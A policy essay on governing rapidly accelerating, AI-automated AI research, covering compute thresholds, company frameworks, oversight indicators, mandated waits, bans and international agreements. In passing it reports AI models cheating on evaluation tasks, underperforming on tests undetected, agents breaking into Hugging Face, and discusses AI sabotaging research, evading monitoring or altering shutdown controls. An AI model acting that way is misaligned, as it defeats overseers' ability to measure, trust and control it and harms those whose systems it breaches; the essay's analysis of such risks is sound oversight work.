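The European Union's AI Act takes part of this decision away from companies. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through the products and services that use the model. This definition excludes a bank failure unrelated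 to AI, even though such a failure could be systemic in the ordinary sense.

The law presumes that a model is in this class if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A developer cannot avoid these duties by rating its own model as harmless, although it can argue that a model should be exempt.

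Rapid algorithmic progress would weaken a threshold based on compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 10²⁵ calculations today will need a tenth as many in about two years. At ten times that pace, the same drop would take about two and a half months. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold or change the threshold itself, but someone first has to discover that a smaller model is dangerous, and officials then have to act.

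The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code separately lists automated AI research, along with self-improvement and evading human oversight, among the abilities that companies should consider as possible sources of systemic risk. A signatory would therefore examine automated research mainly for whether it could make another danger, such as loss of control, more likely.

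This approach makes sense for a single model, because faster research does not hurt anyone directly. It works less well if the pace itself is the danger. A company could show that each of its models was safe enough when tested, while the stream of new models left hospitals, courts and regulators with less and less time to adapt. Signatories also define their own risk tiers, so the Code has many of the same measurement problems as the companies' frameworks.

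### How much progress happens before a trigger

A difficulty with OpenAI's lagging indicator is that it applies only after progress has run at five times its 2024 speed for "several months." If "several" means six, the company will have made two and a half years' worth of progress by then, measured at the 2024 speed. In OpenAI's example, a model generation takes four weeks, down from an implied 20 or so, which means six generations could pass before the indicator applies.

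| Condition | Time it takes | Progress in that time at the old speed |
|---|---|---|
| One generation at five times the speed | 4 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Five times the speed for 3 months | 3 months | 15 months |
| Five times the speed for 6 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| Twice the speed for a year | 12 months | 24 months |

The last row shows Anthropic's threshold if the company waited a full year to confirm it. Total progress is almost as great, but society has twice as long to respond, and the company could estimate the pace earlier.

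A May 2026 critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, puts the delay at about three years, slightly more than the calculation gives. The calculation favors OpenAI because it assumes that progress jumps to five times the old speed. If the speed instead rose steadily to that level over six months, those months would add another 18 months of progress. OpenAI would then have made four years of progress in one before the indicator applied. Progress could also keep accelerating past fivefold, as the critique predicts.

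The critique also objects that the indicator is hardly measurable, because OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or "several months", or specify how to compare releases. As an example of the poor data, it cites an Epoch AI estimate of how long algorithms take to double in efficiency, which has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The upper end is about three times the lower, so a large acceleration could be hard to distinguish from error.

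The other objection is that OpenAI certifies its own models. Outside organisations had tested GPT-5.5's biological and cybersecurity abilities, but none had evaluated self-improvement. OpenAI partly addressed this in July, when METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the model cheated so often on METR's tasks that METR did not consider its measurement of the model's time horizon robust. Using other results and information from OpenAI, METR still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. Fully automated research is closer to the Critical threshold than to High, so METR's judgement did not independently confirm OpenAI's rating. For GPT-6 Astra, the self-improvement section of the system card lists only OpenAI's own tests.

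Another clause lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. According to the critique, OpenAI would have to acknowledge this publicly, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk. These conditions do limit OpenAI, but it would again be assessing itself, while under pressure to keep up.

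The critique proposes that companies halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, roughly the time a good researcher might need for a conference paper, and that an independent body measure it. A rule fixed in advance would be much harder to reinterpret. But someone would first have to build much longer tests, because METR's collection has far too few long tasks to measure a two-month horizon. The cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol also shows that even measurements of shorter horizons can be unreliable.

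OpenAI's design is easier to defend if the lagging indicator is a backstop. A company does not have to wait for it, since a superhuman research agent is enough by itself to meet the threshold. Such an agent could exist before progress reached five times its old speed, because experiments and training runs would still take time. Many good AI assistants might also speed up research fivefold without any of them being superhuman, so the two indicators together cover more paths than either would alone.

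A measure of actual progress is also harder for a model to evade. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests without being caught when instructed to. A model that hid its research ability this way might avoid meeting the leading indicator, but if it were speeding up OpenAI's research, the speedup would still appear in the company's progress.

The high multiple also reduces false alarms. METR's estimate for Anthropic is so uncertain that a company with a twofold trigger might halt because of statistical noise or an unusually good year, whereas it would be very unlikely to measure a sustained fivefold acceleration by accident. But a late trigger leaves less time to act. For self-improvement, acting too late looks worse than a false alarm, since a company can resume research after an unnecessary pause but cannot take back two years of progress. A better compromise would be to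 require a review after the first generation produced in a fifth of the old time. The review would come after 20 weeks' worth of progress instead of 30 months', and could establish whether the acceleration was real.

The critique goes too far in dismissing the leading indicator for applying only once AI is already better than the best human researchers. A company that stopped at that point would still avoid whatever such an agent would go on to build. The more serious weakness is that OpenAI specifies no test for the indicator. Its current tests include bug fixing and small training runs, and a perfect score on all of them would not show that a model could choose research questions better than any person.

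### What the frameworks assume about continuity

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety explicitly assumes that AI progress will be roughly continuous, which other frameworks mostly leave implicit. Under this assumption, gradual increases in compute and research effort should not produce large jumps in ability. If that is right, developers can apply what they learn from the problems of today's models to slightly stronger ones.

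The assumption can hold even if progress is very fast, as long as ability rises in step with research effort. But at ten times the ordinary pace, a company that tests its models every six months would see five years' worth of ordinary progress between tests. Testing after each fixed increase in ability or compute would keep the amount of progress between tests constant, but the tests would have to be much faster.

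Outside evaluators are already short of time. OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, could not complete its planned tests of how easily people can monitor GPT-6 Astra when it works as an agent, which made the Institute's analysis less thorough. In July, OpenAI also replaced its self-improvement tests because models were nearing the maximum score on one, and another contained problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions. If progress were five times as fast, a test that now stays useful for a year would last less than three months.

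Anthropic's policy once included an explicit margin for continuous progress. Its tests were meant to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach a dangerous ability. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin and that it could not confidently predict the margin with its methods. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

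How much time such a margin would provide depends on how fast effective compute grows. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year.

| Pace of progress | Time to use up a sixfold margin |
|---|---|
| Today's | About 8 months |
| Five times as fast | About 7 weeks |
| Ten times as fast | About 3.5 weeks |
| A discovery that makes training six times as efficient | None, once the company uses it |

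In the middle rows, progress is continuous and the tests still give a warning, but a short one. In the last row, the company never trains a model that would set off the warning. One model scores well below the threshold on every test, and the next is already past it. OpenAI's plan to use the High level to prepare for Critical would fail the same way if a model went straight from below High to Critical.

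Even if a model's general ability improves smoothly, one dangerous ability can cross a practical threshold. Frameworks that set separate thresholds for dangerous abilities protect against this better than those that use a single general scale, but only for the abilities that someone thought to test.

Some safeguards do not depend on predicting the next model's level. A developer can treat every new model as potentially Critical, keep it isolated, and relax the restrictions only after testing it. OpenAI moved in this direction with GPT-6 Astra, when it began requiring alignment tests before internal use and a period of restricted use before most staff could use the model as a coding agent. These precautions delay every model, including the many that turn out to be ordinary, and a company that believes a rival is close behind will be tempted to shorten them.

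## What governments and companies can do about progress that outruns them

Governments can respond to faster AI progress early, on weak evidence, or wait for clear evidence and risk having no time left to act. If a safety law passed in early 2027 and its main measures took 18 months to start, they would begin in the second half of 2028, about a year after Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. But if no intelligence explosion came, the law would have cost companies money and delayed useful products for little benefit.

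Chan and colleagues, quoted by Olson, warn that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close", though they consider an explosion far from certain. One way to deal with this is to start with measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes 23 such "low-regret" recommendations. It responds to Pacing the Frontier, an open letter of July 2026 in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* adds that preparing to slow down is different from slowing down. With good preparation, AI might even advance faster than it does today at an acceptable risk.

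In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that measures which only keep options open were not enough. He wrote that transparency laws and data collection had once seemed like all that was possible, but that Claude Mythos Preview had made the risks undeniable. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

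### What binds, what is voluntary and what is proposed

Very little binding law deals with the pace of AI progress. The European Union's AI Act regulates individual models, and California's SB 53 requires leading developers to publish a safety framework.

President Trump and AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for all AI, on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Any new law would take much longer to put in place, but a company that misses one of these deadlines breaks only a voluntary commitment.

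Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, but none had become law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the first three bills in the table. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What it would add | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | A federal regulator and evaluations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
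| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | A company may use a model for research long before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar) | A ban on superintelligent AI and its "precursors", and a pause in advanced development | Depends on definitions that may cover existing systems |

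Amodei has outlined a law but has not published a bill. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess a model when they start training it or using it internally, and regulators could block either step. Covering internal use matters for self-improvement because a model can speed up research without going on sale.

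### Visibility into automated research

Companies could start now to report how they use AI in research, which is the measure with the broadest support. Almost all of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured transparency, but they were split on "red lines" that would trigger a major response.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators. Many of them concern what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Suppose 100 researchers spend their whole 40-hour week checking 1,000 experiments, which gives them four hours for each. If AI systems start running 10,000 experiments a week and the staff stays the same, each experiment gets 24 minutes. A company's oversight could fall behind in this way even if its safety rules stayed the same.

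The table lists six of the indicators, with some ways in which each could mislead.

| Indicator | What a company would report | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each kind of work, including checking | People may approve work they do not understand |
| High-stakes decisions | How far AI decides matters such as what to train | A person may formally approve a choice that AI made |
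| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to sabotage research or evade oversight | A low count may mean the company missed some |
| Use of compute | Shares for training, experiments and AI researchers | More compute need not produce more discoveries |
| Capital share | How much research spending goes to equipment instead of staff | Chip prices also affect it |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do | Practice may differ from the list |

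Indicators are most useful in combination. If AI makes more of the important decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, that is worse than either change alone. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide the company that matters most. If AI does 10% of the research at four companies and 90% at a fifth, the average is only 26%.

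The unpublished figures that Cunningham and colleagues request, such as how companies divide their research budgets, would instead help estimate how strong the feedback loop is. The researchers chose measures they think companies could publish without giving away much. Companies could also publish the length of each improvement cycle. To calculate it, a regulator would need only the dates when the company began using a model for research and when it began using the successor that model helped build. If that interval fell from six months to three and then to six weeks, with similar gains each time, progress would be accelerating. Companies that update their models continuously would need a rule for what counts as a successor.

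None of these figures shows by itself when to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that nobody has settled what value of any indicator would mean excessive risk. Anthropic reports several of these figures but has not said which values would make it limit automation. Reviews of past defects also come too late to prevent those defects. In another proposed check, a company tells an AI system to sabotage research and sees whether its monitoring catches the sabotage. The paper notes that this mainly tests automated monitors. A company could pass even if the people in charge no longer understood how the research works.

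Auditors inside the companies could catch problems that a list of figures misses. Amodei models this idea on banking supervision. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports that neither company has fully done so, partly to protect trade secrets. thezvi also worries that companies could game the required reports, since Anthropic has already written one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another as its actual policy.

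Auditors also need some power to act on what they find. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, recounts that outside testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether its Astra model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. A law could require a company to keep a model out of research until its auditors had finished, which would give the company a reason to answer their questions quickly.

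### Speed limits on capability growth

Chan and colleagues recommend a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities, and Ord mentions a monthly cap on the increase as one possible form. The simplest version would use a general score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. A government that wanted to hold growth to today's pace could cap it at about 17 points a year.

Measuring compliance would be difficult. Seventeen points a year is about 1.4 a month, hardly more than the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so measurement error would often determine whether a company appeared to meet a monthly cap. A yearly cap would be easier to measure but slow to react. At ten times today's pace, a company would use up the year's allowance in five weeks. A cap on acceleration would also be hard to enforce, because METR's estimate for Anthropic is too imprecise to show whether the company has doubled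 its pace.

Companies could also evade a cap. They could choose favourable benchmarks, or divide one strong model's abilities among several specialised models that each score lower. A model might underperform on the tests, as GPT-6 Astra can when instructed to. Even a company that obeyed the cap could save better algorithms while it waited, then make a large jump in capability as soon as the rules allowed.

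A limit on compute would be easier to check, because chips are physical and training runs use a lot of power. If the number of chips stayed fixed, effective compute would grow about threefold a year, down from 13.5-fold. But like the EU's compute threshold, the limit would weaken if AI sped up the search for better algorithms.

Amodei prefers to tie limits on capability to safety. A company could not train or deploy a model above a certain threshold until its safety measures had improved to match. This makes more sense than a fixed number of points, since a fast but well-understood advance may be less dangerous than a slow one that nobody can control. But safety is even harder to measure than capability, and Amodei gives no values for either. A government agency would have to set them.

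### Required waits between models

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period. After training a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt. Anthropic has begun a 14-day version on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen it over time.

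A wait sets a minimum length for each improvement cycle. The table shows how many cycles fit in a year if each must finish before the next begins. The last column assumes that AI has cut the rest of the cycle to ten days.

| Required wait | If the rest of the cycle takes no time | If it takes 90 days | If it takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 4.1 | 36.5 |
| 14 days | 26 | 3.5 | 15 |
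| 60 days | 6.1 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The wait slows progress most when cycles become very short. If each ten-day cycle makes algorithms 1.5 times as efficient, efficiency rises about 2.7 million-fold in a year with no wait, about 480-fold with a 14-day wait, and about 8-fold with a 60-day wait. By Ord's theorem, any fixed wait also prevents the loop from reaching infinity in a finite time, if every improvement has to go through it.

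In practice, the effect would be smaller because research would continue during the wait. A company could still use its previous model, which might be only slightly worse, and put more improvements into the next one. Gould and Bostock added the proposal to the AI Futures Project's model of an intelligence explosion (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026). The 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and the 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had argued that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months.

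These results depend on a forecasting model whose authors have repeatedly had to revise their dates. Besides any overall delay, sixty days would give evaluators time to study each new model before it influenced its successor. That would be useful even if superintelligence arrived only four months later, because the UK AI Security Institute has already run out of time to finish testing one model.

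The wait would also need careful definitions. A company could avoid it with a series of small upgrades, none "significantly" more capable than the last. It could also have the new model produce training data for an old one, then use the old one for research. The safety exemption is necessary, but some safety work also makes models more capable. For example, better methods for catching a model's mistakes make it both safer and better at research.

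### Bans and companies that stop alone

A ban would avoid having to choose a safe speed, but it would have to define what is banned. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) objects that the definitions in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act cover existing systems. The objection is serious because today's models already outperform people at some of the relevant work. For example, a ban on any system that designs AI experiments better than human experts could cover Claude Opus 5.5, which needed less than half as much computing as the experts on TasteVal. A definition that required a system to be better than people at everything would spare today's products, but it might not apply until after the dangerous period had begun.

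Casar has called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The ban would still have to define what counts as recursive self-improvement, since, as Amodei points out, companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips. It could cover only models that build their successors with no human involvement, but a company might then comply by having an employee approve plans without understanding them. The law would have to require some proof of understanding, such as having the responsible staff explain a change and predict its effects before training begins.

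Companies could also stop without waiting for a law. The mathematician Olle Häggström supports this approach, which advocates call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that if dangerous superintelligence is six generations away, Anthropic's 14-day wait for each generation will gain at most 84 days. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

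Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely, but he considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Part of the reasoning is that a leading company can pressure others to match its safety practices. thezvi replies that a company can also do this from second place, and that staying in the lead encourages others to race. Neither side has direct evidence about what the others would do if a leading company stopped.

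So far, companies have paused only briefly. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) and Diario TI report that Anthropic has postponed the main training phase of its next model from November to January, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and put new frontier releases on hold. At a rate of 17 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a six-week delay equals about 2 points of progress. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended some training in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face, then suspended training again, this time of its most advanced models, after finding more bad behaviour. These pauses show that companies can stop a large project at short notice, but each company chose when to resume, and rivals gained ground in the meantime.

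Companies could avoid some of the disadvantage of slowing down alone by agreeing to slow down together. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter urging all frontier companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", with third parties checking compliance. Such an agreement could take effect sooner than a law, but it would depend on every important company joining and staying in.

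### Agreements between countries

A slowdown in one country could let another take the lead, so most plans eventually require an international agreement. Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on the treaties that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles, though Scientific American found the proposal short on specifics.

Inspectors could count missiles, but counting chips wouldn't show whether they were training a forbidden model, serving customers or running permitted research. Countries would probably need to track large stocks of chips and check what runs on them, without exposing trade secrets or military work. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop verification tools before they need an agreement. Even good tools might miss better algorithms, which an AI system could develop on a modest number of chips and a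 spy could copy.

Countries could share information about incidents sooner. An agreed channel would let one government ask another whether a cyberattack was deliberate or came from an AI system that was out of control. The United States and China announced such a channel after a summit in September. Governments don't have to agree about the pace of AI to use one, but it works only if a government learns of an incident quickly and is willing to admit it.

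Chan and colleagues also want states to clarify how deterrence would apply to an intelligence explosion. If a government would treat a rival's attempt to gain a decisive lead as a threat, the rival should know that before trying. Clear warnings could prevent accidental escalation, but they could also commit a government to a confrontation over a rumour it cannot check. They would be safer alongside inspections and a working hotline.

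Public statements have become somewhat more favourable to an agreement. InfoCom reports that Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States would reject any globalist scheme to control AI. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump refused a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and that, according to China's account, AI should stay "always under human control".

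Britain has gone further in public. In a November 30 speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident reporting and independent checks. None of the three governments has accepted a limit on how fast its companies may develop AI. "Human control" is also vague enough that countries could endorse it while disagreeing about what a person must understand or approve.

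### Emergency plans that need no forecast

Some preparation is useful whether an intelligence explosion comes in 2027, in 2050 or never. A hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers is safer from AI-designed attacks, attacks by ordinary criminals and power failures. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for cyberattacks, biological threats, mass job losses, international instability and loss of control over AI. They also want citizens, courts and legislatures to have the means to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

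These plans can use events as triggers, so they don't depend on predicting dates. For example, if the same AI model failed at three banks on one day, regulators could order all banks to switch to a backup system. The banks would need a backup that did not rely on the same model, and staff who had practised using the backup. Governments would also have to decide in advance who could give the order, since a dispute over authority could delay the switch when hours matter.

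To reduce the risk of losing control of AI, Chan and colleagues recommend that AI research take place in secure environments cut off from outside networks, and that somebody be able to shut down high-stakes experiments. A shutdown switch that depends on software the AI can alter would be unreliable, so engineers would need a separate way to cut power or connections. Investigators also need suitable tools, since the Hugging Face incident was so large that the outside researchers who examined it had to use AI to analyse the records.

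Emergency plans cannot do much about harm that builds up without a clear event. They also become outdated if nobody practises them, and a plan for the failure of one model may not work against a far more capable one.

### Objections to slowing down

Leading companies might use regulation to protect themselves from competition. By June 2026, critics had already accused Amodei of wanting strict rules to lock in Anthropic's dominance, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted more such accusations. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that only companies with large legal teams could afford to comply, and that Amodei's plan does nothing to control the officials who would have the power to shut AI down.

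Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier companies, so they would spare small firms but still burden a newcomer that caught up. A proposal's details are a better guide to its purpose than its author's motives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that an OpenAI plan gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure danger or choose assessors. Amodei's outline also leaves the thresholds blank, but it would let states set stricter rules and keep companies liable for harm, neither of which protects an incumbent much. Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to answer. Publishing the reasons for each decision and allowing quick court appeals would limit abuse, though an appeal could take longer than the wait itself.

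How much ground a delay loses depends on how long it lasts and which rivals also delay. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. An American company that delayed alone for four months could therefore lose its lead, which is why a rule for all of them is fairer than a voluntary wait. The same delay could also use up much of the country's lead over China. Amodei would offset this with tighter controls on chip exports and on Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres. Such controls could give American companies more time, but they may make an agreement with China harder to reach. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), China already suspects that the calls for a slowdown are meant to stop it from catching up.

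Delay would also postpone benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a treatment would prevent 500,000 deaths a year, a 126-day delay could lead to more than 170,000 deaths. This estimate assumes that the treatment has to wait for the next AI model, but it may have to wait for clinical trials anyway. Rodriguez points out that if companies stopped building stronger models, people could still use today's, which have many untried uses in medicine and science. A pause in building new models would therefore still delay some benefits, but fewer than limits on the use of existing models would.

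Enforcement may be the hardest practical problem, because self-improvement happens in private data centres. Observer recommends slowing only the release of new models, much as drug companies test a medicine before selling it. This is far easier to enforce, since releases are public. But an unreleased AI model, unlike an unreleased drug, can help invent its successor. Limiting only releases might even free up chips for research.

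To enforce limits on internal use, auditors would need records of which model performed each task, kept on systems that neither the model nor the research team could alter. Auditors could compare these records with power use and question staff, and legal protection for whistleblowers would help uncover secret projects. A project using only a few chips might still escape notice, but a large training run would be much harder to hide.

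### Preparing to slow down or stopping now

Chan and colleagues propose building the means to slow AI progress and using them if needed. Their report carries weight because its authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, who know how their companies use AI, although they signed it as individuals. Critics such as Häggström and Casar think the danger already justifies stopping AI progress. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Casar's demand to "ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

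The disagreement is partly about whether people would recognise the need to stop in time, and past experience is not very reassuring. Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast its progress was accelerating, and the latest forecasts moved by a year or more after a single study. Waiting for a clear signal could easily mean acting too late. But an immediate ban by one country would face the same gaps in verification, and it would give up large benefits even though the evidence still suggests the feedback loop is probably too weak to sustain itself.

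Governments could make a slowdown the default once certain conditions are met. For example, if a company's improvement cycles fell below three months, a 60-day wait could automatically double and stay at that length until auditors had examined the new model and approved a shorter wait. The slowdown would take effect without officials having to prove that an explosion had begun, and a company that wanted to move faster would have to supply the evidence. Such a rule would need auditors, reliable records and an agreed definition of a cycle, and governments can start work on those without settling when, or whether, an explosion will come.
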